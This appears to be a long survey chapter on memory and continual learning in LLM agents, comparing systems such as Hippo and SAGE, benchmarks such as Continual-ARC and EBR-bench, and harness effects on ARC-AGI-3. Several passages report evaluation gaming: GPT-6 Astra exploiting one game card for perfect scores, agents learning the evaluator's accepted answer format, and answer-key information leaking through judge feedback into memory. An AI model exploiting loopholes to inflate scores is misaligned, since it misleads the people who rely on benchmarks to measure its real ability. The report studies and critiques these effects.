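| Humanity's Last Exam | 788 | 342 | 5 → 235 | 17.9% | 38.7% |

Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard academic questions in eight subject areas. The baseline in both rows can still retrieve and run skills, but it cannot repair them or create new ones. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of improving the skills, but it doesn't show how much the whole store adds.

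Scores on the training questions rose much further, from 65.1% to 91.6% on GAIA. These scores should carry little weight, because the agent was retrying questions after a judge with the correct answer had told it that its answer was wrong.

The GAIA test result is hard to interpret. The developers found that the agent never used most of its improved skills on the test questions, because GAIA's questions have little in common. The gain of about nine questions must therefore come from a few skills or from some other difference between the two versions. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the agent often reused a skill from one biology question on another.

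Other results also suggest that gains depend on how similar new tasks are to old ones. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.888 across benchmarks between the gain from memory and the similarity of training and test questions, though with so few benchmarks one unusual case could change it a good deal. In Hippo's WebArena runs, the memory already held a lesson from a task built on the same template for about half of the recorded queries (363 of 752). Two tasks built on the same template might be to find the customer with the most orders and the customer with the second most.

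Memory can also help an agent with tasks harder than those it learned from. Fan and colleagues tested SAGE on the 18 most difficult operations in their kernel benchmark. It solved 7 when it worked on those alone, 11 when they were mixed with 25 easier operations, and 14 when it finished the easier ones first. All three runs started from the same memory and allowed the same effort per operation, and each operation was scored before SAGE could learn from it. This is good evidence that the earlier experience caused the gain, although both groups of tasks involve the same chip and programming language.

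They then tested GLM-5.2, with its existing memory, on 16 more complex operations from a different library. SAGE solved 11, a lower rate than on the original benchmark. It kept learning during the test, so the result reflects both the memory it started with and what it learned along the way.

### Models of different strength

Memory might only make up for weakness, in which case its benefit would shrink as models improve. The results so far don't support this. Hippo's gains were about the same for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Haiku 4.5, although GPT-5.6 Sol had less room to improve. In the kernel experiments, the strongest model gained the most:

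| Fixed model | Parameters | No earlier experience | Fixed store | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 billion | 1.1% | 21.6% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 18.2% | 37.5% | 64.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 42.0% | 59.1% | 95.5% |

U-Mem's gains show no clear relation to model strength. On HotpotQA, it raised the score of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters by 14.6 points and that of the 14-billion version by 5.2, but it raised the score of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.2. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, all four models tested gained between 4 and 7.3 points. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points.

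A stronger model has less left to learn, but it also writes better lessons and follows them more reliably. Hippo's records illustrate the second effect. Lessons from tasks where all eight attempts had failed raised success on later tasks by 3.3 points, compared with 13.0 points when a minority of attempts had succeeded and 23.0 when a majority had. This fits the earlier observation that a model that never succeeds has no correct solution to learn from.

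Some of these gains are as large as the gap between two models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with SAGE produced more working kernels than GLM-5.2 without earlier experience (64.8% against 42.0%), though it has well under half as many parameters. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Flash with Hippo scored 81.6%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol without memory (81.5%), but on WebArena it was still almost 18 points behind. A compute-equivalent gain for Hippo would therefore depend heavily on which benchmark an evaluator used.

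Wu and colleagues also compared memory with further training by fine-tuning the two Qwen models on the same four benchmarks, using reinforcement learning with LoRA. U-Mem equalled or beat fine-tuning in all eight comparisons. On HotpotQA, for example, the smaller model scored 52.4% with U-Mem and 46.6% with fine-tuning. More training might have reversed some of these results, since the margins were often within the variation between runs. Even so, the two methods produced similar improvements, and only fine-tuning would have added to the models' training compute.

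### Giving one model's store to another

If a memory works with models other than the one that wrote it, someone can copy the file and pass on the improvement in seconds; otherwise, each agent must learn for itself.

Fan and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They had GLM-5.2 build a SAGE memory, then gave that memory to the two weaker models and allowed no further learning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 72.7% of the operations with GLM's memory, compared with 64.8% with its own, and Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 40.9%, compared with 31.8%. Both stayed far below GLM-5.2's 95.5%, so they gained some of its knowledge but not its skill in using that knowledge.

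The comparison may favour the donated memory. The recipients worked on the same 88 operations that GLM-5.2 had learned from, so the memory may have held lessons about the kernels they had to write. Their scores with their own memories are also identical to those from the main experiment, in which every operation was new to them. A stricter test would use operations that neither model had seen.

Fan and colleagues also gave a newer model, GLM-5.3, a memory built on the original benchmark and tested it on the second library of 16 operations. It solved 13, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. A company that upgrades the model behind an agent and keeps its files would hope for this kind of improvement. However, Fan and colleagues did not run GLM-5.3 without the memory, so the newer model may have done better for reasons unrelated to the memory.

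Other systems are designed to pass knowledge between models. In ArcMemo, GPT-4.1 wrote the memory entries that o4-mini used. Because U-Mem gets help from stronger models, its agent may be copying from them more than it learns from experience. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, a version that learned only from successful attempts still scored 50.8%, 13 points above the model without memory, which suggests that copying plays a small part on that benchmark. Song and colleagues have not tested whether a small model can use lessons that a larger one wrote with Hippo.

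### Answer keys, retries and the choice of baseline

Much depends on how the agent finds out whether it succeeded. On WebArena, Hippo's judge sees the reference answer and the official result. The agent never sees the reference answer to its current task, but the judge's comments can carry information from reference answers into the memory.

In one example, the agent had to work out how much a customer had spent on home decoration on a certain day. Without memory, it answered $260.69 in all eight attempts, and all were marked wrong. With Hippo, it answered $265.69 each time, which was correct. The extra $5 was the item's share of the shipping cost. The agent had learned to include shipping from an earlier question about food spending, because the judge had compared the failed answers with the answer key. Learning how this benchmark counts is useful, but it isn't evidence of greater general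 ability.

Access to the answer key can also produce bad lessons. In an earlier version of Hippo, the model that wrote the lessons could read the reference answer directly. One question asked which projects with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to, and the reference answer was that there were none. The model wrote a lesson to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. Three related questions did have answers, but the agent retrieved the lesson, replied "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each. After Song and colleagues changed the system, the agent learned to sort the projects by stars and check the numbers, and then succeeded every time.

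Results that don't rely on an answer key deserve more confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, Hippo's judge saw only the problem, the agent's work and its proposed fix, and the gains of 7.0 to 8.1 points were about as large as those on WebArena. SAGE learns from whether a kernel compiles, gives correct results and runs quickly, which a programmer could also measure. Feedback like this exists in much of software engineering but is harder to get in fields such as legal advice, where a mistake may not show for years.

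An agent with memory might have done as well without it by spending the same effort on the task at hand. Song and colleagues, who built Hippo, argue that every memory system should have to beat simple retries. On four of the WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts on average, but it solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. With Hippo, an average of 71.8% of attempts on those sites succeeded. The 73.6% and 71.8% figures are not equivalent, because someone has to recognise the right answer among the eight tries. But Hippo also makes eight attempts at a task to write one lesson, so these results do not clearly show that it beats simple retries.

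Hippo's advantage would have to come from reuse, because a later agent can succeed in a single attempt once a lesson exists. Song and colleagues put the cost of Hippo at $2.17 per task, compared with $1.93 without memory, but both figures cover eight attempts. An ordinary agent would make only one, so the learning phase costs much more relative to ordinary use than these figures suggest.

A small number of extra steps or attempts can help an agent as much as a weak memory system does. When Song and colleagues let the agent without memory take 50 steps per attempt instead of 30, it scored higher on WebArena than both AWM and ReasoningBank with all four models. Ho and colleagues found that ArcMemo's advantage shrank as they allowed more attempts, since the model could rediscover the same ideas on its own. With the maximum number of attempts, o4-mini could solve 73 of their 100 puzzles without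 memory, so memory could lead to new solutions on only the other 27.

There is also some doubt about whether agents use the content of their lessons at all. Song and colleagues discuss *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the condensed lessons in several memory systems with meaningless symbols. Success rates did not consistently fall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the lessons were too general to be useful. Song and colleagues respond with case studies in which the agent's behaviour follows the stored advice closely, as with the shipping cost. These case studies are persuasive for the tasks they describe, but Hippo's builders selected them. Running the full benchmark with scrambled lessons would show how much of the average gain depends on the lessons' content.

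## Benchmarks that test learning over a sequence of tasks

In 2026, several groups created benchmarks for any system that learns from experience and used them to test existing products and published designs. They generally found smaller gains than the builders of memory systems had found, and in some cases no gains.

### Telling a strong model from one that learns

An ordinary benchmark consists of separate questions, and the system starts each one afresh. The questions cover as much ground as possible, so solving one rarely helps with the next. A high score therefore shows only what the system could do before the test began. Letting it keep notes between questions wouldn't change much, because it would have little to learn. A score that rises during the test doesn't prove learning, since the later questions may be easier.

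Asawa and colleagues therefore built *Continual Learning Bench* around facts that a system can discover only during the test. Each sequence of problems had to meet three conditions. Systems must start well below the maximum score, the problems must share some structure that helps with later ones, such as the layout of a database, and the system must receive feedback it can learn from, such as error messages. Two or three specialists then checked whether each sequence was realistic and whether experience should improve the results.

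The gain (stateful score minus stateless score) cancels out how hard each problem is. To compare sequences with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the system's room for improvement:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Suppose a system averages 0.40 without its earlier experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0. It gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or a quarter of its headroom. A second system that goes from 0.80 to 0.82 scores higher in both conditions, but it gained only a tenth of its headroom.

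Dividing by headroom can also make a small change look large. A system that goes from 0.95 to 0.97 captures 40% of its headroom. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which measures every system from the same baseline, GPT-5.4's stateless score.

### Continual Learning Bench

The benchmark has six sequences, with 301 problems in total.

| Sequence | Problems | What a system can learn | Basis of the score |
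|---|---|---|---|
| Product database | 40 questions | Table names and data formats, some of which change halfway | Share of the query budget saved |
| Shared codebase | 19 reported issues | How the code is organised | Few steps per issue |
| Radio spectrum | 90 scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | Overlap with the true map |
| Clinical studies | 20 studies | How differently coded studies fit together | Accuracy of survival estimates |
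| Poker | 120 hands | The weaknesses of an opponent with a fixed strategy | Profit |
| Furniture sales | 12 forecasts | Growth patterns of individual stores | Forecast accuracy |

In one example from the radio sequence, a transmitter at 395 MHz appeared in two of the first six scans and was silent in the seventh. A system that remembers the earlier scans can report it as present but inactive, while one that sees only the seventh will miss it.

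Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a method for keeping experience. The simplest method was full-context learning. In another, the model updated a notepad at every step. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE maintains its growing list of advice. They also tested two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which summarise their history when it grows too long. The table shows the three models they tested with more than one method. The cost is for one run through all six sequences.

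| Model | How it kept experience | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
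| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full context | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

Dedicated memory systems had no dependable advantage over keeping the full history in context. This is a safer conclusion than the one Asawa and colleagues draw, that full-context learning outperforms dedicated memory. ACE supports their view, with less than half the gain of full context on the same model at more than three times the cost. But Mem0 did as well as full context for the same price, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad was slightly ahead. The sequences are also short compared with months of real use, in which the full history would eventually stop fitting into the context.

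The averages hide large differences between sequences. Claude Code captured 65.1% of its headroom on furniture sales and 43.6% on the database. The system with the highest average gain, Sonnet 4.6 with full context, learned very little from the clinical studies, the codebase or the poker hands. Correlations in the clinical studies seem to have misled every system.

The best result is 25.4%, but even an ideal learner could not capture all of the remaining three quarters. In the radio sequence, the scoring counts all 13 channels from the start, but most of the narrow ones stay silent during the first 30 scans, so no system could know about them yet. Human scores would give a better idea of what is possible, and Snorkel AI, which co-developed the benchmark, is still working on them.

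In late November 2026, the leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain listed the same 12 systems, with slightly different figures. Claude Code and full context with Sonnet 4.6 both had gains of 24.1%, and ACE had a gain of 7.7%. Mem0, at 22.4%, had moved ahead of full context with GPT-5.4, at 18.9%. The leaderboard has no results for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so its figures describe the systems of spring 2026.

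### Skill libraries compared with plain history

If a full history works as well as a memory system, a skill library may also add little. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks in each of five fields: healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. The tasks get harder, and later ones often need skills practised in earlier ones. After each task, the agent sees the evaluator's feedback and can write or revise skills.

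Experience helped in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field and raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.51. The normalised gain calculated from these averages is about 13% of the headroom.

Guan and colleagues then added a version that kept the history and feedback but could not write skills. They ran it with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three of the fields. On tasks where every version produced a valid answer, the average score was 0.469 without experience, 0.585 with the history and feedback alone, and 0.582 with the skill library as well, so adding the skill library did not improve the average.

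The library's effect depended on the kind of task. It beat the plain history in five of six comparisons on questions with a single short answer and tied in the sixth, but the plain history was better in five of six on open-ended questions. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills keep a procedure stable but can tie the agent too closely to earlier solutions. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) also found that learned skills help most on tasks that follow a clear, reusable routine and can lower performance on open-ended ones.

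Some of the improvement may come from learning how to present an answer. On healthcare questions with a single short answer, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.321 without experience and 0.857 both with the history alone and with skills. A few dozen rounds of feedback seem unlikely to teach a model that much medicine, but they could easily teach it which format the evaluator accepts. Knowing the format is useful, but it is weak evidence of medical ability.

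A larger skill library also did not mean better learning. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Many of its skills seem to have been too specific to the task they came from.

AgentCL, by Shu and colleagues (2026), also controls how tasks follow one another. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), the benchmark uses sequences of coding, research and language reasoning tasks to evaluate memory and the ability to combine knowledge across tasks. Its tasks come from a fixed pool and appear once or return unchanged, so an agent can succeed on a repeated task by remembering the old answer.

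### Continual-ARC: returning puzzles and a metered budget

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and avoids this problem by generating a new grid each time a puzzle returns. The hidden rule stays the same, but no remembered answer fits the new grid.

The system starts with only the input grid and a label that identifies the puzzle. It may request up to eight worked examples and make up to eight wrong attempts, and each example or wrong attempt uses one unit of a 16-unit budget. The only feedback after an attempt is whether the answer was correct. Failing to solve the puzzle counts as using all 16 units, so giving up never uses less of the budget than asking for help. A system that requests three examples and makes one mistake before it succeeds has used 4 units, or 25% of the budget.

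The main sequence contains 25 puzzles with eight versions of each. About four puzzles are in use at any time, and a puzzle typically disappears for about thirty rounds before it returns. Lenton and colleagues then freeze the system and test it on 100 further versions of the same puzzles. They compare how much of its budget it uses with how much the same system uses when its memory is wiped before every puzzle. If it uses 15% of the budget with memory and 20% without, memory has reduced its use by a quarter.

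The main experiments used two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3 Flash, in an agent harness called prime-agent. Two simpler systems served as comparisons. One only stores the examples it has bought and shows them again for free. The other has the model write a program for each puzzle, then automatically stores the program and runs it when the puzzle returns.

| What the system kept | Saved, Qwen3.5-9B | Saved, GLM-5.3 Flash |
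|---|---|---|
| Only the examples it had bought | 37% | 44% |
| Whatever prime-agent stored unprompted | −1% | 25% |
| As much as possible, on request | 2% | 26% |
| One checked program per puzzle, on request | 3% | 74% |
| One program per puzzle, handled automatically | 65% | 81% |

With its standard instructions, prime-agent did worse than a system that only stored old examples. The 25% for GLM-5.3 Flash comes from three runs, while the paper's main results table gives 12%, with a margin of error that includes zero. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, produced no measurable savings in prime-agent or in two other harnesses, hermes-agent and openclaw. In each case, the model's instructions stated that puzzles would return and that examples cost money.

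Lenton and colleagues read the stored files to find out why. GLM-5.3 Flash had written down the rule for every puzzle, but prime-agent showed the model only six entries at a time and selected them before receiving the puzzle. The model received the right rule on 40 of 154 returns. With GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent carried an entry over to later sessions only if the model marked it as global, and the model never did. In hermes-agent, the saved skills loaded each time, but they contained general advice that didn't reduce spending. And openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory.

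Asking the agent to save as much as possible raised GPT-6 Luna's savings to 42% in prime-agent but made no clear difference in the other two harnesses. When Lenton and colleagues instead told the agent to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it, GPT-6 Luna saved between 62% and 72% in all three harnesses. The harnesses could therefore support this kind of learning, but the models did not identify what was worth keeping without guidance.

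The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, had no measurable savings with guidance alone, or with more than 100 notes and files written by GLM-5.3 Flash. It saved 34% when it received both the guidance and programs that GLM-5.3 Flash had written under the same guidance.

Two details make the results for unprompted harnesses less certain. Some of prime-agent's own skills, including one for refining what it had learned, failed to load during the runs, so its normal performance may be better. Lenton also works for a company that builds agent systems, though it built none of the three harnesses. The records of every run are public, so the harnesses' developers can check them.

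### EBR-bench: practice at a board game

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced EBR-bench, which uses a longer and less tidy task, in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Agents repeatedly play the opening section of Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised how to play it well. A playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

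In the July experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played 10 or 30 games. They could take notes, and only the last fifth of their games counted. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the score of an experienced player who completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

The agents kept making the same mistakes. In this game, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and random play takes 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1. The agents also tried few different decks, although they could use most of their games to experiment. With a strategy guide by an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so they evidently had trouble following good advice as well as finding good strategies themselves. A more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

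The finding that AI doesn't improve with practice soon became outdated. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page describes a later experiment on learning. It compares an agent's best score at the end of ten playthroughs with its best score when it has only two and must do well immediately. The difference was around zero or negative for July's models. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI attributes the change to better note-taking by stronger models.

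High scores on this benchmark can have causes other than practice. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single card, which lets players avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. The best human player had used the card too, but Epoch AI has since banned it to measure broader learning. It's impossible to tell from a perfect score alone whether Astra discovered the trick through practice or saw it in the first game.

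The results also depend on when the harness summarises a long history. Summarising at 250,000 tokens rather than near the context limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Those differences equal about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as much as most leading models gained from practice. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, concluded that the set-up holds back the models' ability to learn. Epoch AI accepts that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the upper limit of that ability, but prefers to test models with little help. Giving agents 18 playthroughs instead of ten made little difference.

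### Why the builders' results are stronger

Converting the results to normalised gains removes part of the disagreement. Hippo's gain with GPT-5.6 Sol on WebArena is 24%, close to the best average on Continual Learning Bench. But SAGE's gain with GLM-5.2 is 92%, so a large difference still needs explaining.

One reason is that builders often compare their system with an agent that has no memory. ACE also beat that baseline on Continual Learning Bench, but it fell well short of an agent that kept its full history. In Continual-ARC, saved examples alone beat every harness that ran on its standard instructions. A memory system can thus outperform an agent with no memory and still do worse than a much simpler method.

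The benchmarks also give agents less help in finding the right lesson. Hippo's judge could see the correct answers on WebArena, whereas an agent in Continual-ARC is told only whether its answer is correct and has to pay for any further information. In EBR-bench, agents aren't told what the 21 objectives are. When the structure is hidden like this, a lesson based on a few observations is more likely to be wrong.

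Wrong lessons can last a long time. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often held on to early, mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that condensed 2,416 memory entries into 106. The agent had inferred its move limit from a bar on the screen, filed the limit under a heading for confirmed facts and relied on it from then on. The summary did not record that the limit was only an inference.

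Even a correct lesson can become false when the environment changes, as the product database does halfway through. Asawa and colleagues therefore measured the gain on the first problem after each change separately from the gain on later problems. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 showed almost no gain on that first problem. Most of their improvement came from repeated practice with one version of the environment, and they lost much of it at the next change.

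Retrieval causes its own failures, as GLM-5.3 Flash's unread rules illustrate. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests retrieval separately on a sequence of code repairs, keeping the proposed skills and the decisions to accept them the same and changing only which tasks could retrieve them. This change alone determined whether a skill that was useful for one family of tasks raised or lowered overall performance.

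The most important reason is probably that builders fit their memory systems to the work. SAGE stores knowledge about programming a chip because its developers knew the agent would need it. The guidance in Continual-ARC also fitted memory to the work, and raised GLM-5.3 Flash's saving from 25% to 74% without any change to the model or the harness software. A general-purpose product has to select what to store before its future tasks are known. *SCLATE* (2026), which compares three harnesses and ten models with several memory systems, also found that models differ widely in how they use the same harness and memory, so a result for one combination may be a poor guide to another.

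The benchmarks have a bias in the opposite direction. Their designers look for tasks that current systems do badly, and Asawa and colleagues include only tasks with a low starting score. Everyday work may contain many patterns that are easier to learn. The EBR-bench results have also changed rapidly, which is another reason not to treat the figures from June and July as a lasting limit.

### Cheaper repetition and ability on new tasks

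Memory can help an agent do familiar work with less effort or succeed where it would have failed. In Continual-ARC, GLM-5.3 Flash solved nearly all the returning puzzles with or without memory, but once it had seen every puzzle, memory reduced the share of the budget it used per solved puzzle from 17.5% to 13.6%. In the database sequence of Continual Learning Bench, the best system often scored zero without its history and had a higher minimum score with it, so memory prevented some failures.

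Neither result shows that the agent got better at unfamiliar tasks. Lenton and colleagues tested this separately with 100 puzzles that had not appeared in the sequence. The old and new puzzles use the same basic operations, so an agent that had stored general ideas could have reused them. None of the agents that relied on notes or programs saved a measurable amount. The largest saving was 7%, for GLM-5.3 Flash with guidance, with a margin of error from −2% to 16%.

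Training the weights did help. Lenton and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B with LoRA to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash's responses. The trained model saved 57% on the returning puzzles and 29% on the new ones. Training on 50 puzzles instead of 25 raised the saving on new puzzles to 40%, but training on 100 brought no further improvement.

The training relied on a stronger model that could read the expert guidance, so this isn't a clean comparison of weights and memory. Some of the improvement also came from learning to operate the harness. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B solved 18 of the new puzzles in prime-agent but 31 in a simpler set-up without tools. After training, it solved between 47 and 52, so it must have learned something about the puzzles too. The result fits Xu and colleagues' argument that stored examples generalise less well than a rule learned in the weights, though it covers only one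 small model and one type of puzzle.

Memory sometimes helps with new tasks. In ContinualSkillBench, earlier experience raised most scores even though the tasks differ and share only some of the skills they need. SAGE also solved more of the hardest chip operations after it had worked on easier ones. In both cases, the new tasks belonged to the same field as the old ones. There was little reason to expect the programs in Continual-ARC to solve new puzzles, because each program solves only one.

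The progress on EBR-bench is harder to classify. Each playthrough covers the same opening section, so Claude Opus 5.5's five additional objectives show that it can learn a complex game through practice, but not that it would then start a different game at a higher level. The same doubt applies to a harness that keeps notes on each game in ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of interactive puzzles. According to Lenton and colleagues, the harness has reached the top of the scale on the public games, but its notes are specific to those games and nobody has tested it on others.

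## The same model observed with and without memory

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, reported that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same games. The weights were identical, so the difference must come from the software around them. Other observations from 2026, some from commercial products, allow similar comparisons, but few are this clean.

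### One model in two harnesses

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. Each game has several levels, so a rule discovered on the first can save effort on the next.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

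| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The two headline figures are Astra's best results in each harness, reached at different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. Extra computation can't explain the gap, because Astra used less in the Provider Adapter. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in that harness and finished about 3.66 times faster.

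OpenAI had already found the likely cause in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran the test itself and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later scores for Astra are consistent with it.

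Both harnesses keep some memory, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the gain from having memory over having none. It is also debatable which harness is the natural baseline. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, so the standard harness removes something they depend on. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it tests every company's models under the same conditions, and because it believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games with only its own visible notes. Either way, anyone who tested Astra only in the standard harness would have badly underestimated how well it plays in the set-up its developer intended.

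The same cause may explain an odd result in the standard harness, where Astra did better with its reasoning turned off (35.2%) than at low effort (17.5%). A model that can't reason privately might put more of its thinking into its notes, which the standard harness keeps. ARC Prize offers no explanation, so this is only a guess.

The choice of harness can also distort comparisons between models. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including The Next Web's launch coverage, as the outlet acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra, the newer model, was still far better on the same harness, but by 55 points rather than 92.

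### Memory that lasts for one game

In one game, Astra's notes recorded the coordinates of the control that rotates a piece, the lengths of several moving parts, and the order in which to extend and retract them. ARC Prize also tried a more advanced harness, PRO-LONG, that let Astra write and run code. In a maze game, Astra used it to build what amounts to a small skill library during play, starting with a program to find routes and adding programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols as it met them.

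Most of this material is useful only in the game that produced it. The benchmark tests whether a system can learn a new game quickly, not whether it plays its hundredth game better than its first. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The 99.9% is evidence that keeping information *within* a task matters a great deal, but it is little evidence about an agent that works for months and keeps notes between jobs.

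A harness may also improve results only on the games it suits. ARC Prize's paper introducing the benchmark describes a hand-built harness with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Two environments are too few to estimate an average, but success on one evidently doesn't show that a harness helps in general. The evidence for the Provider Adapter is stronger, because it uses general features from OpenAI's products and ARC Prize tested them on unpublished games.

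### Continual Harness

A harness can be adapted to a task by the people who build it or by the model itself. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with an experiment in which Google's Gemini played Pokémon, a series of role-playing games that take many hours to finish. At first a person watched the runs and edited the harness between them. The system became the first AI to complete Pokémon Blue, Yellow Legacy (a modified game) on hard mode, and Crystal without losing a battle.

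The model was doing some of the editing itself by the time it played Crystal. An author who posts as milkkarten (2026) writes in a summary of the work that the model named its own strategies, wrote truth tables for puzzles and turned loopholes into reusable routines. The author concludes that long tasks of this kind are "a harness problem, not a model-scale problem". The completed games can't support a conclusion that strong, because they show what Gemini and its harness could do together, not how much each contributed.

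Continual Harness automates the editing. Its state has four parts: the standing instructions, a memory of facts, a set of skills, and descriptions of sub-agents, which are helpers the main agent can assign work to. While the agent plays, a separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw record of the run. It checks what the agent seems to have learned, combines related findings, and updates the four parts. The agent continues without restarting, so a lesson from an early level can change how it plays a later one.

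Karten, in a post also titled *Continual Harness*, applied the system to 25 games from ARC-AGI-3 and found that 62% of the agent's actions came from saved skills. The agent therefore used its library heavily, which some of the harnesses in Continual-ARC did not achieve. The percentage doesn't show how much the library improved the score, because the model might have chosen many of the same actions without it. Karten says the next step is to check more strictly whether the evidence supports each lesson.

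The prime-agent harness, which performed poorly in Continual-ARC without guidance, uses the same design. It can therefore keep lessons throughout one long run and lose them all at the end, as happened with GPT-6 Luna.

*Prime Agent* (2026), which describes that harness, mentions that the records of these runs can also be used to train later models. What an agent learns while its weights are fixed can then reach its successor's weights, and only at that point would it add to anyone's training compute.

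### Memory in commercial agents

Companies now sell memory that lasts between sessions. In April 2026, Anthropic added it in public beta to Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for other developers. Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* describes a store of ordinary files that several agents can use at once. A developer might give agents read-only access to files for the whole organisation and let them change the files for a single user. The service logs every change, and developers can restore an earlier version or export the files.

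Anthropic then added dreaming in May, which consolidates an agent's memory in the background between sessions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the launch on 6 May, though Anthropic's announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), is dated 19 May. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, dreaming reads an existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new memory without changing the old one. It can combine the experience of many agents, so it may detect a mistake that several of them make but that no single session would reveal.

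Developers decide how often dreaming runs and whether to review its changes before they take effect, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces “dreaming” for Claude Managed Agents*. At launch, dreaming was a research preview open only to developers who had applied for access.

OpenAI has also used the word "dreaming" since April 2025, for a feature of ChatGPT. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, dates the feature's third version, Dreaming V3, to 2 June 2026. By the middle of 2026, a consumer product and a service for developers both included consolidation, in which a background process reads old conversations and writes a condensed memory for the next one.

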